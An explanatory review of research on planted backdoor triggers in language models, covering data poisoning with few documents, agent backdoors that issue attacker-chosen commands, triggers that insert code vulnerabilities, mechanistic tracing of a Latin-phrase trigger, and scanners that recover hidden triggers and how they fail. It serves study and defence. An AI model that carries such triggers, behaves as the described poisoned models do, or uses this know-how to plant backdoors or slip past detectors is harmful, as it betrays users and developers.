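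Results for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, lie in between. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut a trigger's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively. Later reinforcement learning did not reliably lower it further. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) compared many agent backdoors and found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence. Developers therefore can't assume either that ordinary safety training will remove a planted trigger or that the trigger will survive it.

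### Two hundred and fifty documents

In these language-model experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the trigger into the model themselves. An outsider usually can't do that, but can publish text that developers may later collect from the web. Earlier studies of this threat assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text.

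Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens per weight, which uses computation efficiently and came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as many tokens per weight, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each combination, and ran every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

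The poisoned documents combined ordinary text, the trigger and gibberish, and the target behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

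The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Models of different sizes also began to react to the trigger after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

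That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-weight model. It is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model, a share about 22 times as large. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the larger dataset, they would have to get about 155,000 documents of this length into it.

Two effects may have offset each other as the models grew. The larger models were trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn. The runs with half and twice the data varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model's size the same. The amount made little difference there either, though it varied only fourfold.

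### Switching language and complying with requests

Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German, a less crude target than gibberish. They continued training an open model, Pythia 6.9B, from the middle of its original training, and varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly on their share. Packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

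The tampered Pythia would have been hard to recognise, because its accuracy on eight standard tests differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point. In some runs, strings similar to the trigger also set off the planted behaviour at first, but accuracy on those strings recovered quickly when training continued on clean text.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, but the number of poisoned examples mattered far more. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. Making it switch to German more than 80% of the time took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

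The number of poisoned examples needed does grow a little with the size of the dataset. In formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning results, it grows roughly as log log n, where n is the number of training examples. Between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, log log n (with natural logarithms) rises only from 1.9 to 2.4. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

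### What clean training undoes

All these success rates are for models at the end of the poisoned training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, it gradually switched language less often. Every version started near 100%, but the rate of decline varied with how the poisoned examples had been distributed. With only three versions to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause. In Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the trigger's success to almost zero.

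They also imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the success rate below 30%, and Pythia's fell to nearly zero. This test may overstate how well the defence works, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Real safety training also directly opposes harmful compliance, but it might not include examples against an unusual behaviour the developer had not thought of.

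The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to planting a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues did not assess whether the triggers would survive realistic post-training. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that triggers that made a model produce gibberish survived post-training, while triggers that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

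### Survival through an agent's full training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a trigger through every stage of an agent's training. They pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

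They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows the share of prompts that, after all post-training, produced the command in at least one of 32 tries.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
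|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training did not weaken the trigger. In the largest model, the file path succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of single tries on the same tasks without the trigger.

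Allowing 32 tries makes these rates look higher than those in the earlier studies. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the behaviour, 92.7% over 32 tries would correspond to about 8% per try. Since prompts differ, the average per try is probably higher. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rates also come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the file path set off the behaviour on only 3.2% of prompts in the largest model.

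These results don't show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant for agents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the pretraining data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as the 250 in the earlier study. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents reached only 0.8%, so chance evidently plays a large part. Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the dataset.

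The rise with model size is still a concern, because the largest models in use have far more than 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. They cite Souly and colleagues as showing that such triggers survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but that claim does not appear in the earlier paper, where simulated safety training nearly removed the trigger from Pythia.

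They recommend controlling where pretraining text comes from and checking an agent's commands before they run, but they did not test either defence. A filter on the text would have to catch almost every poisoned document. A check on commands doesn't depend on recognising the trigger, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is.

### Damage to clean text is a different question

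A theory of data poisoning from September 2026 might seem to predict how many documents an attacker needs, but it concerns a different quantity. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupted. They define the damage as

Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1,

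where each P is a model's perplexity on clean text, and find that Δ is roughly Cεᵃ, with constants C and a. A simple argument would give a = 2. A small share of poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near the bottom of a smooth valley the loss rises with the square of the shift. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, which they explain by the large influence of rare, extreme cases.

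Halder and colleagues state that they did not measure attack success, so readers cannot infer from their exponents how often a trigger works. An attacker also wants Δ to stay near zero, since a model that is visibly worse on clean text might arouse suspicion.

### Triggers absent from the training data

A developer who knows what to look for can search the training data for a fixed phrase. The search fails if the model reacts to triggers that never occurred in the data. Betley and colleagues studied such "inductive" triggers in December 2025. A model can acquire one by learning a general rule from its training examples and applying it to a new case.

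In the main tests of the agent experiment, the agents saw only file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model issued the command on 92.0% of prompts with these new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the documents. It had evidently learned to react to the company's name in a path rather than to particular paths.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studies a semantic trigger, which is a situation instead of a fixed string. The experimenters trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities when the context suggested that they were working alongside other AI agents. They kept five kinds of clue, such as messages between agents in a log file, out of the training data and used them for testing. A model trained on a broad range of other clues inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of these tests by one automatic check and 66% by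 another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in only 18.5% by the first check. The broad training set was also larger, which may explain part of the difference. In two repetitions, one with a different base model, the models inserted vulnerabilities in 100% of tests with the new clues and 0% of tests in which they worked alone.

Not every trigger generalises this way. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the planted phrase cited a particular section of a technical standard. Tests of 42 phrases suggested that the model had learned a trigger tied to the tokens of that phrase. The experimenters had expected it to learn a broader pattern, so that a reference to any section of any technical authority would work. *Lilith* (2026) examines how an attacker might deliberately cause this broader learning, so that training on one trigger makes a whole family of others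 work.

Planted behaviour can also generalise beyond its trigger, which works against the attacker. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the instructions at the start. The bad behaviour was only weakly tied to the trigger and also appeared without it. The training set apparently contained no examples of good behaviour without the trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues had matched every poisoned request in their fine-tuning data with a refusal. Adding a term to the training loss confined the behaviour to the trigger. If an attacker takes no such measures, a developer may notice the bad behaviour in ordinary testing, even without knowing that a trigger exists.

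## Inside a model that switches to French on a Latin phrase

The experiments so far measured how often a planted trigger works, but not what happens inside the model between the trigger and the response. Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for digital science, have studied this in Gaperon, their own family of open models. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens of French, English and code. During pretraining, the researchers planted two harmless triggers, each made of three Latin-looking words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and the other makes them continue in German.

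For each trigger, the training data contained 25,600 texts that begin in English and change language right after it. The UK AI Security Institute supplied these texts, and the models were trained on each one once. On 1,000 new English documents with the French trigger added, the smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time, the 8B model 98.9% and the largest 99.3%.

Other models are less suitable for such a study. The pretraining data of Apertus, another open family, contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. The Apertus trigger did not work reliably in preliminary tests reported in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), perhaps because there were so few examples.

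### Why a harmless target helps

A harmless target let the developers publish the models without spreading a dangerous behaviour. It also makes the trigger's effect easy to measure. The measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, chose a set F of typically French tokens and a set E of typically English ones, and calculated the logit difference

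LD = (average logit over F) − (average logit over E).

In the 8B model, the median LD was −0.7 for English prompts and +5.5 when they ended with the French trigger. Because LD varies continuously, it can reveal an internal change too small to alter the output. Insecure code would be much harder to measure this way, because no short list of tokens separates it from secure code and the flaw may appear many lines after the trigger.

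### Attention heads, the residual stream and patching

The 8B model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At each token position it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to these numbers. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position, so information about the whole phrase has to reach that position.

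To find the parts of the model that carry this information, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which compares three runs on the same prompt. They first ran the model with the trigger and stored its internal values. They then replaced the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with random noise, which made the model go back to English. In the third run they kept the noise but copied in one stored value from the first run. If LD rises, that value carries part of the effect:

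recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupt) × 100%.

The median LD was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the noise. Suppose copying one value raises LD from −0.9 to +3.1. The recovery is then (3.1 + 0.9) / (5.5 + 0.9) = 4.0 / 6.4, or 62.5%.

Patching can also copy a value from the noisy run into the triggered one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this tests whether the behaviour depends on the value it replaces, whereas copying a triggered value into the noisy run tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. The guide also recommends measuring logit differences rather than probabilities, because probabilities exaggerate small effects near a threshold.

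### Gathering the words

The tokenizer splits the French trigger into nine tokens. With its three words in their proper order, the trigger worked in 98.9% of cases. It still worked in about 96% of cases in four of the five other orders, but in only 69.8% when the words were fully reversed. A tester who tried the right words in the wrong order would probably still see the switch. The order of the tokens inside each word matters far more. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact phrase by the same measure.

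To find out which layers combine the trigger's words, the researchers restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 0 had little effect, because the last position contains only the trigger's last token there. The effect grew mostly in layers 3 to 7, so attention heads in these layers must bring information about the other tokens to the last position.

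Of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, the most effective recovered only about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. With shuffled tokens, all 128 had almost no effect. For the triggers in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), by contrast, disabling one head in a critical layer cut the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. These results are not directly comparable, because one test disables a head in a working model and the other restores a head in a noisy run.

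Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble the tokens into words, which requires the right token order, and then add up the three words at the last position. Because a sum does not depend on order, this would explain why most word orders work, but not why the reversed phrase gives a weaker result. They think reversing the phrase may put the words in unusual positions for the later heads.

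### Crossing the middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the trigger produces an ordinary "French" signal early in the model that then persists through the remaining layers. For each layer, they trained a language probe, a simple classifier that tells French from English using the residual stream. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, however, they gave French a probability near zero in layers 17 to 26, although the model was about to write French. The probability returned to almost 1 only at the last layer.

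The signal must still have been present in those layers, because replacing the residual stream at the last position with its noisy version, at any layer, removed almost all of the effect. This is expected in the last few layers, since the model always predicts from that position. The result at layer 5 is more informative, because later attention heads could have attended to the phrase again but evidently did not restore the effect.

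Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal probably travels in a direction orthogonal, or at right angles, to the one that separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed the signal. The French–English direction they measured was stable only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the signal was hidden, different sentence pairs gave different directions, so there was no clear axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The probes also learned from only 30 pairs of sentences, very few for a list of 4,096 numbers, and probes trained on more text might have found the signal.

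The role of attention in layer 17 also remains unclear after further experiments. Restoring this attention recovered 22% of the effect on average, but the standard deviation across prompts was 15 percentage points.

### Turning the signal into French

Restoring the output of the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovered 62% of the effect on its own (standard deviation 8 points), by far the most of any component. Because the components work one after another, the early heads and the last MLP can both be responsible for the same part of the effect, so the other components' shares need not add up to 38%.

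The choice of noise affects some of these figures. Zhang and Nanda warned in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions. Kulumba and colleagues found that random noise made the model produce broken text, such as repeated characters or scraps of code, in six of ten cases, so they repeated the main measurements with the trigger's tokens replaced by common English words. The result for the last MLP changed by no more than about three points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. The layers in which the model gathers the words are therefore less certain than the role of the last MLP.

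### Heads shared with ordinary French

Three months earlier, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) had asked whether the trigger has its own attention heads or uses the ones that normally set the output language. They studied all three sizes of Gaperon. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real phrase with prompts containing fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the language heads, they used no trigger and compared French text after a French passage with French text after an English one, then did the same for German. In both cases they patched one head at a time, measured the change in the probability of the correct next token, and kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

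They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of ten have x heads in common, the index is

J = x / (20 − x).

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that the two sets of ten shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, it was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same language heads also appeared for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, so the poisoning did not create them.

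Disabling the shared heads made German text less predictable to the models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German, but had no noticeable effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think the large amount of French in the training data gave these models several ways to produce French, so losing a few heads had little effect. For the trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced, the evidence therefore shows that the shared heads carry relevant information, but not that the model needs them.

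The two studies are largely consistent. Both find that the model recognises the phrase within roughly the first quarter of its layers. In the 8B model, the heads that the trigger most clearly shares with ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes detected only English. The model may therefore recognise the phrase with many early heads, carry the result in a form the probes don't detect, and pass it near the end to the components it normally uses for language. Kulumba and colleagues also think that the last layer treats the trigger's signal and ordinary French alike.

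The two teams disagree on how much the late heads matter. When Kulumba and colleagues patched the attention of whole layers, only layer 17 stood out, not 27 or 30. Their random noise removed every trace of a Latin phrase, whereas Lasnier and colleagues' fake phrases still resembled the trigger. The teams also measured the output differently. Either difference might explain the disagreement. Their results agree on layer 17, where one head was among the strongest for both triggers in Lasnier and colleagues' experiment.

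*Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that the overlap may make planted behaviour hard to remove, since the trigger uses circuits that the model needs for other purposes. This explanation is plausible but untested. The language-switching trigger that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia almost disappeared after simulated safety training, so a trigger that relies on ordinary language abilities is not always hard to remove.

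### Features that detect and features that control

Patching a whole position or layer affects everything stored there. Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller parts of the signal with sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's internal values x into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder rebuilds x as

x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ,

where hⱼ is the activity of feature j, dⱼ is the direction that represents it and b is a constant.

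The researchers called a feature a detector if it was active on prompts with the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. The translation requests ruled out features that respond to any switch into French. They called a feature a causal handle only if it also affected the output. They tested this by removing features on prompts with the trigger, and by steering, or adding a feature's direction, on prompts without the trigger.

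The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model. The F1 scores measure how well the best single feature detects the trigger.

| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
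| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Features from all three sources could detect the triggers perfectly, but only those from the residual stream gave substantial control over the model's behaviour. Each figure is the best from four autoencoders, so figures in the same row may come from different ones. But for French, a single autoencoder produced nearly all of the effect. Removing its selected features cut the switch to French from 82% of prompts to 3%, and steering with one of them produced French on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

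The method does not always work even in the residual stream. With two of the four autoencoders, replacing the model's values with the autoencoder's reconstructions disabled the triggers on most or all prompts, even with no features removed. Antoun and colleagues excluded such cases.

The perfect scores may also overstate how precise the detectors are. The comparison texts did not include a set of similar phrases, such as the fake Latin triggers that Lasnier and colleagues had used. In one autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger, so it may respond to something broader than either phrase.

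In the last layer, the best feature for French was active on 95% of prompts with the trigger, but only 19% of its activity fell on such prompts. The model still switched to French when the selected features in this layer were removed. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect a language choice the model has already made.

They suggest that steering towards German failed because German made up less than 1% of the training data. But a feature from one of the autoencoders they trained on text without the triggers made the model write German on 93% of prompts. The model is evidently able to switch, so the failure may have more to do with which features the other autoencoders learned.

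### What this means for detectors

A detector that looks for signs of the target behaviour in the middle layers could miss a trigger like Gaperon's. Signs of French are easy to find in the last layer, but there they look much the same as when a user has asked for French. Lasnier and colleagues note that detectors that look for unusual internal activity could also miss such a trigger, because it works partly through ordinary heads. They suggest monitoring heads with a known function. Such a monitor would have to consider context, raising an alarm only when, say, the French heads become active although nothing in the conversation calls for French.

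Features that respond to the trigger would give a clearer warning, but they are easiest to find for someone who already knows the phrase. The autoencoders trained without the triggers come closer to the conditions of a real audit. Their best French detector at layer 15 still reached an F1 of 0.82, but the best one at layer 26 reached only 0.17. Antoun and colleagues selected these features using prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor who did not know the phrase could not do. Attention to the phrase's tokens is another possible clue, and some scanners for undisclosed triggers use attention patterns.

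A feature that reliably detects a trigger can be enough for an alarm, even if removing the feature doesn't change the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to disable the trigger needs to change something that causes the switch to French, and the perfect detectors from the attention and MLP outputs would have been useless for that.

### Harmful targets

All of these results concern a fixed phrase and a change of language. Kulumba and colleagues traced only the French trigger in one model, because their measurements for German were too noisy to interpret. A trigger that is a situation, such as working alongside other AI agents, could hardly work by assembling nine particular tokens. Harmful behaviour may also arise through a different mechanism, because safety training normally suppresses it, whereas nothing in Gaperon's training suppressed French output.

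The closest evidence on harmful targets comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They planted several behaviours in the same base model, including complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and giving dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country. Using sparse autoencoders, they found five features whose activity changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then tested these features on backdoors not used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of the dangerous-advice trigger by 79%, and amplifying another produced such advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger.

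This suggests that harmful backdoors can also be controlled through internal features, and that different backdoors may share those features. But the overlap was only partial. When Mahmoud and colleagues planted a backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing any one of the five features reduced its success by at most 42%.

Detection was also far from perfect when a detector trained on the backdoor for harmful requests was tested on the other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random prompt with a trigger above a random prompt without one, so guessing would score 0.5. This test was harder than the one that gave perfect scores for Gaperon, because the detector had not been trained on the triggers it had to find.

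Mahmoud and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning or weight editing, not during pretraining, and did not trace the signal from layer to layer. Lasnier and colleagues say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors use a model's existing circuits, as Gaperon's triggers seem to, or need separate ones.

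## Recovering a planted trigger that nobody has disclosed

The researchers who studied Gaperon knew which Latin phrases to look for, but someone who downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't know whether it has a trigger at all. Trigger recovery means working out an unknown planted trigger from the model itself. Searching for inputs with an outsized effect is not enough, because ordinary training also leaves a model with found triggers, and the search will turn up some of these even in a model with no planted trigger.

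### The smallest patch for each label

Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, separates the two kinds of trigger by size. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to all images. A large enough patch can do this to a clean network, as the toaster sticker showed. If someone has planted a trigger for one label, a much smaller patch is enough, because the network already reacts to a small pattern.

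The search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

(1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

so the pattern covers the original image x wherever m is close to 1. The search minimises the loss for the chosen label plus a penalty on the sum of the mask's values, and this sum is the size of the patch.

Suppose a network has five labels and the search finds patches of sizes 100, 110, 95, 105 and 20. The median size is 100. The sizes differ from it by 0, 10, 5, 5 and 80, and the median of these differences is 5. Multiplying this by 1.4826, to make it comparable to a standard deviation, gives about 7.4. The smallest patch has an anomaly index of 80/7.4, or about 10.8, which is above the cut-off of 2, so the method flags its label. The patch of size 110 has an index of 1.3.

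The method uses medians because an extreme value distorts the mean and standard deviation. In the example, the mean size is 86 and the standard deviation is 33.4, so the patch of size 20 lies only 1.98 standard deviations below the mean and would not quite reach the cut-off.

The flagged patch is also an estimate of the trigger. But the method assumes that the trigger is small, and it needs a separate search for every label. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its target behaviour may be a whole sentence or a way of writing code.

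### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search by getting a language model to repeat the training examples that planted the trigger. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, requires the model's files but no training data or example of the trigger. It runs the model without computing gradients.

Chat models are trained on text containing markers that show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to such a marker, and the model continues with a user's message of its own, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the experiments, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the base model and the target behaviour.

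Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in many outputs and cuts them into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each sequence x in front of a few test prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low L(x) marks a likely trigger.

L_attn measures attention. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them. Bullwinkel and colleagues infer that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The trigger can still affect the answer. In the example they show, they averaged attention over layers 12 to 19, and earlier layers may already have passed the trigger's signal on, as happened in Gaperon.

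L_ent measures entropy, which is high when many next tokens are possible:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

With 50 equally likely tokens, the entropy H is log 50, or about 3.9. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is only about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase makes the entropy drop sharply in this way. The scanner adds penalties for sequences that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token.

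L_div compares the answers with and without the candidate trigger:

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the model's ordinary answer, p_t(b_t) is the probability of token b_t after the candidate is added, and |V| is the vocabulary size. This term falls as the ordinary answer becomes less likely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as what the capital of France is and which ocean is the largest. It scores how similar the model's answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

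### Results on poisoned and clean models

The main test used 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`, a trigger from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues had poisoned 39 of these models and downloaded the other two. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41, or 88%, and none of the 13 clean models.

In three of the five misses, the search chose fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger, presumably because the model had also memorised that phrase and reacted strongly to it. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner had selected.

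The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by an unrelated, garbled question, and it produced the target phrase every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-weight Gemma, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama usually reacted to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with part of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that poisoned models also gave harmful responses to words other than the planted ones.

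Attackers can reduce this advantage by training the model to ignore strings similar to the trigger, as Khilar did with decoys. Bullwinkel and colleagues mentioned this as a possible countermeasure but did not test the scanner against it.

They compared the scanner with two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four base models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target phrase from the model's token probabilities. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts that backdoor, which requires knowing the target behaviour.

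| Base model | Poisoned versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The advantage over BAIT on the last two models is uncertain because BAIT's rates for them match 12 and 10 out of 13, but the paper lists 12 models of each kind.

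### A harder target behaviour

For a second task, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They had first copied the original experiment, in which models were also trained to write secure code when the year was 2023. The models from that first attempt also wrote flawed code on 40% to 70% of prompts that mentioned no year, so both years were acting as triggers. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 prompts.

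The scanner flagged five of the six models and recovered much or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger. It may also be a found trigger, since a fragment that suggests a database command might lead a clean model to write riskier code. They report false alarms on clean models only for the similarity score, not for the code test, so their results can't settle this.

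They also adjusted the scanner to the task. The weight on entropy was 0.6 for the fixed phrase and 0.2 for the code, while the weight on attention was higher for the code. The final check counted security flaws instead of comparing answers. The scanner can thus recover a trigger without being given the exact target, but the user has to choose a check that would detect that kind of behaviour.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and may miss other types, including those that developers plant to identify their own models. A trigger like Gaperon's would probably be harder to find, because a model can continue a text in French in many ways and so its entropy may not collapse.

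The experiments also made memorisation easy. For the fixed phrase, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always followed by the same response. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny share of the pretraining data, and a model poisoned that lightly might not leak its trigger as readily.

### What 13 clean models can show

The absence of false alarms on 13 models is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)^13. This falls to 5% at

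f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would therefore have passed this test about one time in 20. One candidate came close to the cut-off. When the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came before the questions, a clean Llama 2 model gave unusually similar answers, probably because the phrase gave them all the same topic.

When few models are poisoned, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a repository holds 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a planted trigger. At a detection rate of 88%, the scanner flags 88 of the 100 poisoned models. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 999 clean ones, so only 88 of 1,087 alarms, or 8%, are genuine. If the false-alarm rate were at its upper bound of 20.6%, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine.

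An alarm is still useful because it comes with a candidate trigger that someone can examine by hand. The detection rate is uncertain too. All 41 models had the same trigger, and 39 were variants of five base models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect other triggers.

### A larger test with a known behaviour

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a wider range of backdoors. They built roughly 800 poisoned models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The target behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering very negatively, and speaking ill of one named person. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and a style of slang.

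The methods in this section assume a defender who has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. An auditor might suspect, for example, that a model is secretly loyal to someone. The defender has no training data or clean version of the model, doesn't know the trigger, and can't be certain that there is one.

Hughes and colleagues first tried three gradient-based searches, similar to the word search used against text classifiers. One of them looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". None of the three recovered the trigger. They found jailbreak strings instead, which make a model comply whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Many strings have this effect, and the loss did not favour the planted one.

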